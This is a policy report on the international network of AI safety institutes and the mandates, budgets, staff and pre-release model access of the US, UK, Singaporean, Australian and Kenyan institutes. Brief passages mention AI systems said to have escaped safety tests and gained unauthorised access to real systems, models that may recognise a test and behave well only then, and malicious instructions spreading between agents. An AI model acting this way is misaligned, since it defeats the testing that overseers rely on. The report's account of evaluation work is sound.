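# Cooperation among national AI safety institutes: the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Kenya and Australia

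## What AI safety institutes are and how their international network formed

An AI safety institute is a government or government-mandated body that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, and other governments followed within months. Official names vary. The British body is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), successor to the US AI Safety Institute.

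Ten governments also send their institutes, or their closest equivalents, to an international group (the Network) that compares methods and has sometimes tested the same models together. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

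### What an institute does

*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, divides an institute's work into research, testing and guidance. Staff look for better ways to measure and reduce risks, try them on particular models, and turn what they learn into advice for companies and ministries. Governments seldom give all three tasks to one office. CSIS says they did so here because AI is developing quickly and many research questions are still open.

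An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how safely it behaves. For example, to test whether a model will help a fraudster, an institute's staff might write 500 requests for help with scams and give the model a point for each one it refuses. If they keep the requests and scoring rule fixed so that they can compare models, the test is a *benchmark*.

Somebody then has to decide what counts as a refusal, which isn't always obvious, since a model can decline in its first sentence and explain the scam in its third. In *annotation*, people read the answers and label them using a written guide. An *automated judge* is a second AI model that scores the answers instead. It is faster and cheaper than a person but also makes mistakes, so careful evaluators check a sample of its scores by hand.

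Testing is harder when the system is an *agent*, an AI model that uses tools over several steps to complete a task. For example, testers might give the model a mailbox and a payment tool, put a forged invoice in the mailbox, and check whether the model pays it. They have to examine each action as well as the final message.

Testing also depends on access to the model. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run an *open-weight model*, such as Llama 3.1 405B from the US company Meta, which members used in their first joint test. Most of the strongest models are closed, and outsiders can use them only through the developer's service. To test a closed model before its public release, an institute needs the developer to give it access.

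### How it differs from a regulator

An AI safety institute measures and advises, while a regulator enforces rules and can demand documents, fine a company or keep a product off the market. The German government deliberately kept these roles separate when it decided on 8 June 2026 to set up its own institute. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the institute will want developers to show it unreleased models in confidence, and that developers have a reason to refuse if they suspect it will start enforcing rules or pass information to a regulator.

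The worry is concrete in Germany because the new institute began as a small "nucleus" inside the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency, which both have enforcement powers. A company might fear that the agency would use what it learned in confidence to ask the European Commission to act under the EU AI Act. Pralle and colleagues suggest the institute could share general findings about risks but withhold anything about a particular developer.

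The AI Office, which represents the EU in the Network, is an exception to this pattern. It supervises compliance with the AI Act's obligations for developers of general-purpose models.

CSIS compares the institutes with the US agency that crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings. Most manufacturers cooperate willingly because a good rating sells cars, and CSIS hoped that passing an institute's tests might help sell AI models in the same way. The comparison seems generous, since the car agency can also order recalls and people know what a crash test is after some fifty years. CSIS notes that there was no consensus on the steps of an AI evaluation, or even on which models count as "frontier" models, those at the leading edge of capability. Separating the institutes from enforcement also has a drawback. In an article on the planned German institute, Tech Policy Press listed what happens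 when its researchers uncover a serious risk as one of the unsettled questions.

### Why governments want to test models themselves

A national institute lets a government do its own testing instead of relying on companies or allies. Companies have a financial interest in the results, and CSIS lists freedom from that interest among the advantages of a public institute. Pralle and colleagues argue that until Germany builds its own capacity, it can know only what partner institutes abroad choose to share. They don't think the EU's AI Office can fill this gap, because national security remains the responsibility of each member state. The AI Act also defines systemic risk by its effect on the Union market, so a danger to a single country could fall outside the definition.

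In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries joined the European Commission in calling for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the group cited AI systems that had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They wanted qualified outside experts to have enough access to judge the risks, and countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation. The last demand may matter most to small states, because meeting it would not require every country to build a large institute.

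Cooperation could lower the cost somewhat. CSIS expected members of a network to avoid duplicating one another's research and to agree on common definitions, which would spare companies from proving a product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions. It also thought the United States had a stake in the network, because the resulting practices would mainly affect American companies. But CSIS noted that cooperation takes up the time of the few officials who understand the subject, and they already have several other international AI forums to attend.

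### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network's founding text is the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), a one-page annex from the AI Seoul Summit of 21 May 2024, published online by the UK government. Leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed it. They stated that cooperation "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building evaluations jointly, among other activities, and closed with a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The text sets no budget, deadline or duty. In a press release the same day, the UK government described it more firmly, as an agreement committing nations to work together to launch a network.

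The network's membership differs slightly from the list of countries that endorsed the statement. Germany and Italy endorsed it but did not join the network. Kenya joined without having endorsed it, though its minister took part in a broader declaration the next day, as The World and Japan Database's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) records. According to CSIS, the change became clear in September 2024, when the US secretaries of commerce and state announced the initial members. Kenya is the only African member. China, which had attended the Bletchley summit, is not a member, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted at the time.

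Members met for the first time in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024 and adopted a mission statement with four areas of work. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) planned to:

- advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and share relevant results;
- work towards common best practices for testing, which "may include" joint tests and the exchange of domestic results;
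- help members reach shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test;
- include countries in all regions and at all levels of development, by sharing information and technical tools.

Each of the four carries the qualifier "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". A member that keeps its results to itself therefore breaks no promise.

The statement was made on behalf of "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", so a government without an institute could join by naming an office to represent it. CSIS observed in 2024 that France, Kenya and Australia were joining before they had an official institute. France had a partnership between its national metrology laboratory and a computer science institute to develop evaluation methods. The number of members is therefore a poor guide to how many of them could run an evaluation alone.

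The US institute became the first chair, and the agenda for the meeting itself included governance and how often to meet. According to the *FACT SHEET* on the launch from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US institute, members came to San Francisco having finished a pilot joint test and agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility. Governments and foundations also announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, which is AI-generated material such as faked images and voices. The pledges add up to that total only if a single year of the Australian and Korean money is counted; Korea alone pledged $7.2 million over four years. The funders made these pledges separately, and none was a budget for the Network.

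### The meetings of 2025 and 2026

After San Francisco, the Network met mostly alongside events that its experts had reason to attend anyway. Its directors gathered in Vancouver in July 2025 during the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and members published their third joint test and a research agenda on AI-generated content. In early December they met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, another large AI research conference. There they confirmed the new name, and the United Kingdom became Network Coordinator.

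In February 2026 members published a list of points they agreed on about good evaluation practice. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* accompanied the list and announced a further meeting at the India AI Impact Summit that month. The next recorded meeting was in Seoul in July 2026, again alongside ICML, and coincided with the release of the Network's first guidance document for outside evaluators. Members said they would next work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

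Who actually came is harder to establish than who belongs. Official accounts usually recite the ten members and leave out the attendance.

| Meeting | What the record shows about attendance |
|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2024 | Institutes and offices of all ten members, by the mission statement |
| Vancouver, July 2025 | Nine members on Australia's list, which does not include Kenya |
| San Diego, December 2025 | CAISI hosted; official accounts name the members, with no attendance list |
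| India AI Impact Summit, February 2026 | Members announced the meeting in advance; no attendance list |
| Seoul, July 2026 | UK AISI names the ten members, with no attendance list |

The Vancouver entry is based on an account by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which wrote that Australia "joined representatives from" eight other members and named each of them, but not Kenya. The caption of its group photograph has nine names. This is decent evidence that Kenya sent nobody in person, though Kenyan experts may have joined remotely. It does not cast doubt on Kenya's membership, since every official list since then includes the country. For Seoul, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) credits blog posts to the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes, but this does not show who travelled there.

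### Why "safety" left the name

The UK government's press release of 9 December 2025, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, briefly attributes the change to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development" and to the need for evaluation science to keep up with the technology. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* accepted this explanation largely without question.

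Others saw the Network's renaming as the latest in a series. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, reported it a day before the press release, citing a draft document that described a "re-focus". The British institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name early in 2025, and CAISI had replaced the US AI Safety Institute that June. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), written shortly before the Network's renaming, argued that British policy had moved away from safety to align with American priorities. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, is more cautious about causes. It acknowledges that each institute's renaming had its own, but finds that together they shift the main public purpose away from checking models for catastrophic risks before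 release.

The American account partly supports the political reading. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part in the Network to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also credited CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024, although CAISI did not take that name until about seven months later.

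Members' written statements came to put less emphasis on safety. In 2024 members wrote of solutions that would "minimize harm", but the British press release of 2025 uses the word "safety" only as part of the old name. By February 2026 members were listing as an open question whether an evaluation needs a "risk model" at all, meaning a theory of how what it measures could lead to real-world harm. The argument used to promote the work hardly changed, however. At the San Francisco launch the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, argued that "Safety breeds trust. Trust speeds adoption", as Jackson (2024) reports in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*. A year later the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made much the same argument but started from trust.

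*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) judges the Network more harshly, arguing that the United States withdrew from joint testing and that the Network's coordinating role is now "increasingly nominal". The claim of American withdrawal has a basis. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which coded each member's role in the joint tests, records no American role in the third. But American representatives were in Vancouver when members published that test, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting five months later. The decline is clearer in joint testing as a whole, since the same study, from November 2026, found no published joint test after July 2025. The meetings and guidance work continued.

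### Since July 2026

There is no sign of an eleventh member or a new coordinator since the Seoul meeting. Germany is the most likely candidate to join. Pralle and colleagues read its joint statements with Britain and France as showing that it intends its institute to become part of the wider group.

The Network has gained some political recognition. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November, recognises that the Network can help make evaluation methods and results comparable and accessible across regions. The passage is about dangerous misuse and loss of control, so the Network is still associated with these older concerns despite its new name. Only four of its members (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom) signed the declaration, and of those only Canada had also joined September's call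 for mandatory testing.

The coordinator's role may soon need to be filled again. In February, UK AISI described it as Britain's role "in 2026", and no government appears to have announced who will hold it in 2027.

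## Legal standing, money and staff of the five institutes

Each country has one seat in the Network, but the British institute has over a hundred technical staff, while Kenya's representative is a diplomat. Ministers tend to describe their own institutes as world-class, so a fair comparison must use facts that outsiders can check.

*Maturity* means how far an institute can choose, run, repeat and publish tests with its own staff, money, computing power and model access. Seven indicators give a reasonable idea of it:

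- **Founding act:** the law, order or ministerial decision that created the institute. A statute protects it better than a decision, which the next minister can reverse.
- **Host body:** the ministry, agency or university that houses the institute.
- **Operating date:** when work began, which may be long after the announcement.
- **Budget:** an amount and a period, and whether the government has promised the money or spent it.
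- **Technical staff:** people who can build and run evaluations, leaving out policy officials.
- **Computing power:** an institute needs this even when the model is free. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A server with eight 80-gigabyte processors can't hold them.
- **Published tests:** reports that let others see the method and the result.

Access to unreleased models matters too, but it depends more on agreements with developers and on the law than on an institute's size.

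In the table, "promised" marks an announcement or allocation, and "in place" marks something that exists or has happened. "Not stated" means that the officials and journalists who describe the institute don't mention the item, though it may still exist. All the budget figures are allocations, so no entry is marked "spent".

| Indicator | United States | United Kingdom | Singapore | Australia | Kenya |
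|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding act | In place: ministerial decision, renewed June 2025. Promised: a statute, in a pending bill | In place: directorate of a ministry | In place: government designation, 2024 | In place: ministerial decision, announced November 2025 | Not stated for an institute; the president appointed a technology envoy in March 2024 |
| Host body | In place: NIST, in the Commerce Department | In place: Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | In place: Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | In place: Department of Industry, Science and Resources | In place: envoy's office. Testing body not stated |
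| Operating date | In place: announced November 2023, first money in fiscal 2024 | In place: announced November 2023 | In place: 2024 | In place: by July 2026 | Not stated |
| Budget | Promised: up to US$10 million for fiscal 2026 | Promised: about A$460 million in the 2025 spending review | Promised: about A$11 million a year | Promised: A$29.9 million over four years | Not stated |
| Technical staff | In place: number not stated | In place: over 100 | Not stated | In place: number not stated | Not stated |
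| Computing power | Not stated | In place: amount not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Promised: national data centres, not an institute's own |
| Published tests | In place: its own and joint | In place: its own and joint | In place: joint | In place: joint. Promised: first project results in late 2026 | In place: joint, as a participant |

### United States: a fixed host and a third name

The American institute has changed its name twice but has stayed in NIST. When it became CAISI, the US Department of Commerce said the institute would "continue to operate within NIST". By October 2026 it had become CAISSI. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists duties much like those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISI is still the more convenient name because most of the relevant events happened under it.

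The centre still has no statute of its own. On 25 June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill that would give it one (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the $20 million limit to a House rule that keeps such bills under a ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

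Congress has funded the institute more consistently than it has legislated for it, though the sums have been small. For fiscal 2024 it gave NIST up to $10 million to start the institute while cutting NIST's overall budget by nearly 12%, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute*. In July 2024 the institute won another $10 million from a federal fund for modernising government technology, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). The fiscal 2026 wording, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million, the same ceiling as in fiscal 2024, goes through CAISI.

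Published totals for CAISI's 2026 funding differ. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives $10 million a year. Transformer gives about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from the modernisation fund, spread over two years. Transformer doesn't say whether this loan is the 2024 award, which a member of Congress described to FedScoop as a one-time grant. The higher total is a better guide to what CAISI could spend in 2026, while the lower one is a better guide to what it can expect from Congress each year.

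CAISI's headcount is harder to establish. NIST's careers page describes "small" teams in Washington and San Francisco, open only to US citizens. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff. The British institute says it has over 100, so CAISI would have a few dozen if both counts cover the same kind of staff. CAISI's staff are well regarded, and Transformer names Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models, as its head of AI safety.

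CAISI also draws on staff from other agencies through TRAINS, its taskforce on national security risks. By May 2026, the taskforce included participants from more than ten federal agencies, according to NIST. Its specialists from the Defense and Energy departments, among others, give CAISI access to a range of weapons-related expertise that a small centre could hardly employ itself.

CAISI's leadership has been much less stable than its budget. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

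Control over the centre has shifted towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited both men to co-manage the centre. The two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press described the new reporting line as informal. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

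Political control matters most for an institute's maturity when it covers publication, because an institute that needs political permission to publish doesn't control the last step of its own tests. In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the US centre, CAISI. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd cited reports of an order to stop publishing findings on frontier models and asked Kratsios and Cairncross to let the centre publish the research "to the extent possible" (*CAISI Letter*, 2026).

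The centre has continued to publish some research, although by November the Associated Press was reporting that it had stopped altogether. NIST's publication list includes assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.2 (released on 16 June) and GLM-5.3 (released on 14 August). It also includes a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much AI improves a person's ability to do a task, which is open for comments until February 2027. The list is consistent with a narrower restriction on reports about American companies' models. That would still be serious, because those companies make the strongest models.

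### United Kingdom: the largest staff and budget

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like its Australian counterpart, it is part of a ministry and has no separate legal existence to protect it from a reorganisation. According to its home page, it has "over 100 technical staff", including former senior staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and is still recruiting quickly. On the same page, the institute promises recruits "substantial funding and computing resources" but gives no amount for either.

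The budget figures for the UK institute come from Australian sources. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) puts its allocation in the UK's 2025 spending review at around A$460 million. That review set day-to-day budgets for three years and investment budgets for four. Spread evenly, the allocation would be A$153 million a year over three years or A$115 million over four. *AI on a budget*, a report by Dudley-Nicholson for the Australian news agency AAP, gives an annual figure of $120 million, presumably in Australian dollars. The two accounts are compatible if most of the money runs over four years, so A$120 million a year is a reasonable though unaudited working figure.

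The institute has produced plenty of research. In a recent study of how far open-weight models trail the leading closed models in cyber capability, its staff found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap they had measured through most of 2025 was six to ten months. Tracking such a gap requires repeating a test on new models, which is one of the things that maturity is meant to capture. Another study, on how AI models persuade people, appeared in the journal *Science*.

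The British institute's findings also reach developers. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by CAISI. Money or skill alone may not explain the difference, because CAISI's staff may have found problems that neither they nor the companies made public, and in 2026 they were working under a publication restriction.

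Connections inside government probably also help. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, was previously chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Transformer considers the British institute more influential with its own government than CAISI is in Washington, though neither can compel a company to do anything.

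### Singapore: a university centre with a modest budget

Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, so the government did not have to build a new organisation. The institute's size is hard to judge from outside because a university centre can draw on academics and students who have other duties.

Weatherall puts the Singapore institute's budget at around A$11 million a year, roughly a tenth of the British institute's, and gives no staff number. Despite its smaller budget, Singapore joined Japan and the UK in leading the Network's joint test of models in different languages.

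### Australia: from borrowed researchers to a small institute

Australia took part in joint tests before it had an institute. The industry department represented the country and drew on other organisations for technical expertise. For the multilingual test, the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) credits researchers from Data61 (the digital research arm of the national science agency CSIRO), the Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence, Mileva Security Labs and the AI institute at the University of New South Wales.

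The Australian government committed to an institute at the Seoul summit in May 2024 but took about eighteen months to announce one. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, announced it in November 2025, placing it inside his own department and expecting it to be running "early in 2026". He declined to name a budget but said in *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* that the amount would appear in the government's mid-year budget update and that the institute would be "funded to do its job properly".

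Sources differ on that amount. Dudley-Nicholson reports A$29.9 million over four years, with A$3.5 million in the first financial year, while Weatherall gives A$29.4 million for the same period. The first figure is probably more reliable, because it comes from coverage of a parliamentary hearing where the responsible minister defended the institute's funding. The difference is less than 2%, too small to affect any comparison with other countries.

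At that Senate estimates hearing, where senators question ministers about spending, the independent senator David Pocock asked why Australia was giving its institute so much less than Britain or Canada gave theirs. He also asked why the government had not announced its choice of Kate Conroy, the air force's AI lead, as the institute's first general manager. He said the government was "really out of step with most Australians" on AI.

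Ayres replied that the institute had received "substantial investment" and was only one part of a three-part national AI plan. He added that the department was recruiting more staff and had set the institute up "much like the UK and Canadian safety institutes", within the relevant ministry. The British institute does sit within its ministry, but Pocock had asked about scale, not structure. With a sixteenth of the British institute's money, Australia's does not have the same kind of capability. Pocock's comparison with Canada was weaker, because the Canadian institute has about A$50 million over five years, only a third more a year than Australia's.

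The institute's exact start date is unclear. In April 2026 the department held information sessions about establishing it, and in May Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes. In July the assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, told a conference in Sydney that the institute was already testing frontier models with technical partners in its "first month of operations". Taken literally, that puts the start in June or July, a few months later than Ayres had expected, but Charlton may only have meant that testing began within a month of opening.

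The same speech (Charlton, *AI Safety Forum*) gives the fullest account of the institute's staff. The team included people who had worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind, and Professor Paul Salmon was about to join as safety science research lead. Charlton gave no headcount. He called the institute "a national testing capability", but the speech named no completed test.

The Australian institute's first projects still depend on the researchers Australia relied on before it had an institute. Its staff and the Gradient Institute are studying what happens when many AI agents interact, for example how a malicious instruction or a mistake spreads from one agent to the next. CSIRO leads the other project, on how people can oversee and check capable AI systems at scale, and the government expected results in late 2026. This is a sensible way for a new institute to begin, but it means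 much of Australia's testing ability is still outside the institute.

Computing power is another gap. Weatherall points to an assessment by the Tech Policy Design Institute that Australia needs to secure more of it for research and public-interest work. Participants in the Sydney conference also strongly supported a much larger budget for the institute.

### Kenya: a diplomatic office without a testing institute

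In practice, a diplomat represents Kenya in the Network. President William Ruto appointed Philip Thigo as Special Envoy on Technology in March 2024, and Mabonga's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* describes him representing the country in San Francisco that November. Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* places his office within the Office of the President and the State Department for Foreign Affairs. Its job is to represent Kenya in international discussions of technology, and it has done this well. Thigo was one of six Africans on a 39-member UN advisory body on AI, and Kenya led a UN resolution on AI's environmental effects.

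Opoku argues that Kenya is ahead of most African countries because of coordination, not resources. The argument holds for winning seats in international bodies, where a well-briefed envoy can achieve a lot with little money. But testing requires people to write the tasks, pay for the computing and check the scores, and an envoy's office has no obvious way to do this alone.

More recent changes at home have added coordination rather than testing capacity. On 30 June 2026 the Cabinet set up a standing committee on AI to steer the national strategy and align policy across ministries. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, from a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, sets this beside a draft policy that would create several more bodies:

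- a national steering committee;
- a council established by law;
- a secretariat in the information and communications ministry;
- technical working groups.

An AI bill is also before parliament. CIPIT mentions no AI safety institute among the existing or proposed bodies, and neither CIPIT nor Opoku mentions a founding act, budget or technical staff for one.

The working groups might take on evaluations later. Kenya's national AI strategy, launched in March 2025, also plans local data centres for high-performance computing, which researchers could use for testing. These plans are for the country as a whole, and Kenya doesn't yet have an institute that could use the data centres. Kenya took part in the multilingual joint test, which shows that it can find people to contribute to an evaluation, as Australia did before 2026.

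### What the budgets come to in one currency

Budgets are compared here in Australian dollars because Weatherall's article of 14 July 2026 uses them for the British, Singaporean and Canadian budgets. The American budget must be converted. The Associated Press puts it at about an eighth of the British one, which makes the British budget about US$80 million. If this is the same budget that AAP puts at A$120 million, a US dollar is worth about A$1.50. The rate is rough, but an error of a few cents wouldn't change the order of the budgets.

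| Institute | Published allocation | Average per year | Compared with Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About A$460 million over three to four years | A$115–153 million | 15–21 times |
| United States | US$10–15 million for 2026 | A$15–22 million | 2–3 times |
| Singapore | About A$11 million a year | A$11 million | 1.5 times |
| Canada, for scale | About A$50 million over five years | A$10 million | 1.3 times |
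| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years | A$7.5 million | 1 |

Kenya has no budget figure to compare. Of the other four institutes, the British one has by far the largest budget. The American, Singaporean and Australian budgets are broadly similar in size, which is striking because the United States has the leading AI companies.

Published ratios of the British to the American budget vary more than the underlying amounts, mostly because sources differ on whether to count the American loan. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, the Associated Press at about eight times, and *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), at roughly ten times. Transformer uses a CAISI figure of US$15 million and the Associated Press uses US$10 million, so they imply similar British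 budgets of just under US$90 million and about US$80 million. If the FAS proposal also used US$10 million, its ratio implies about US$100 million.

Averages also don't show how an institute's funding grows. Australia's A$3.5 million in the first year is about one thirty-fourth of the British annual budget. The remaining A$26.4 million averages A$8.8 million a year, or about one-fourteenth. Either ratio would have been fair to use, the first for Pocock's argument and the second for Ayres's.

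A bigger problem is that the budgets don't cover the same things. CAISI's US$10 million is part of at least US$55 million for AI work at NIST, and CAISI's duties include working with other NIST staff on guidelines and standards. Counting the whole US$55 million would raise the American figure to about A$82 million, and the British budget would be about one and a half times as large instead of eight times. That would be an overcount, because much of NIST's AI research is unrelated to testing frontier models. But counting only the US$10 million leaves out the specialists whom other agencies lend to the TRAINS taskforce, so the right figure is somewhere in between.

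The British institute gives research grants, so some of its budget pays for work by people it doesn't employ. In Australia, CSIRO contributes researchers to a joint project, and some of their cost may fall on CSIRO's own budget. The same research could therefore count towards the institute's spending in one country but not in the other.

Computing power could distort the comparison even more, because it is expensive and governments can supply it in several ways. One institute might rent it from a cloud company and record the full cost, while another might use a national supercomputer or credits from a developer and record almost nothing. None of the five budgets is broken down in enough detail to show how much this affects the comparison. The ratios are good enough to show that Britain has invested far more than Australia, but not that it can run sixteen times as many tests.

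All of these sums are small compared with what developers spend. Weatherall notes that OpenAI alone spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, or about US$52 million a day. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of the British institute's annual budget in less than two days and Australia's in a little over two hours.

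## Access to AI models before release, and the legal powers behind it

A bigger budget doesn't give an institute access to a model that its developer is keeping private. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them, as Stan reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Bloomberg called the British institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, and it had the staff and money to test the models, but it still had to wait.

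*Pre-release access* is a developer's permission for an outside body to test a model before the public can use it. Unlike budgets, which differ by degrees, this access is closer to all or nothing. Without it, an institute can't start testing a model until it is also available to people who want to misuse it. A few companies, most of them American, own the strongest models and decide who sees them early, though in 2026 the US government increasingly made that decision for them.

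### How a pre-release test works

Developers and institutes publish few details of these tests. However, NIST's announcement of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives a fair picture of the American tests.

Before a test, the institute and the developer must agree on which models it covers, how early the testers will get them, who may see the results and how the institute will protect the developer's trade secrets. These agreements are voluntary and can change with political priorities. CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI plan.

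The developer then supplies the model, usually by giving testers an account on its servers instead of a copy of the model. According to NIST, developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers want these because safeguards can hide what a model can do. If a model refuses to break into a copy of a bank's payment system, for example, testers learn that the safeguard worked once, but not whether the model has the skill or what a criminal who got around the safeguard would gain. A version that doesn't refuse lets them measure the skill directly. They can then test the ordinary version to see how hard its safeguards are to defeat.

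The institute chooses and runs its own tasks. It has good reason to keep some secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them. Other tasks are sensitive because checking a model's knowledge of weapons requires writing down what a correct answer looks like. The American agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce.

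The findings go to the developer and to officials. NIST says the agreements are meant to support information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding in government of what AI can do. It does not list informing the public as a purpose. Outsiders may see only a few lines in the developer's safety documentation, where some of the British institute's findings have appeared.

Neither CAISI nor the British institute can block a release, so the developer mostly decides how to respond to what an institute finds. It can retrain the model, add a filter, delay the launch or go ahead as planned. Timing matters because a developer who hears about a serious fault a month before launch has time to fix it, but with only a night's notice will probably just document it.

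### Access to outputs and access to internals

Testers with access to a model's *outputs* can send it requests and record its answers and actions. Access to its *internals* lets them examine its trained parameters or the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Some testers also want to see the training data and records of how the developer trained the model.

Access to a model's internals matters most when the model behaves well during a test for the wrong reason. If it refuses 500 requests for help with scams, testers who see only its outputs know only that it refused. Testers with access to the internals could also look for signs that the model had recognised the test, or retrain a copy slightly to see whether an ability that seemed missing comes back. These methods are still imperfect, so even full access wouldn't settle every question.

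A developer can give testers a model without safeguards but no access to its internals. The testers would use the model through the same kind of account as the public version and see only its answers. NIST's announcement mentions models with safeguards removed but does not mention parameters.

Because the parameters of open-weight models are public, a small institute can study the internal workings of a model that is some months behind the most capable ones. A much richer institute may see only the outputs of the newest closed models.

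The five countries have reached very different points:

| Country | Documented access | Legal power to require access |
|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI's agreements with five developers | None in the June 2026 order, which is voluntary. The government has used export controls to force models off the market |
| United Kingdom | Pre-release tests of leading developers' models, interrupted in September 2026 | None |
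| Singapore | Models used in joint tests | The institute is a university centre, not a regulator |
| Australia | Frontier models, by a minister's account; whether before release is unclear | Proposed in November 2026 |
| Kenya | A cooperation declaration with Anthropic | A pending bill with audits by a commissioner |

### United States: agreements, an order and export controls

CAISI has the most formal access of the five institutes. Its predecessor announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI announced agreements with those three companies in May 2026, bringing the total to five of the leading American developers. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. NIST appears to include assessments of released models in that total,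 so the number of pre-release tests is probably lower.

NIST called CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing commercial AI. Four weeks later, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the leading role in early access to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency instead. The NSA's director uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

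The order does not name CAISI, but the agencies in charge must consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, and CAISI could contribute that way. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, notes that an earlier draft from May left the commerce secretary out of the consultation.

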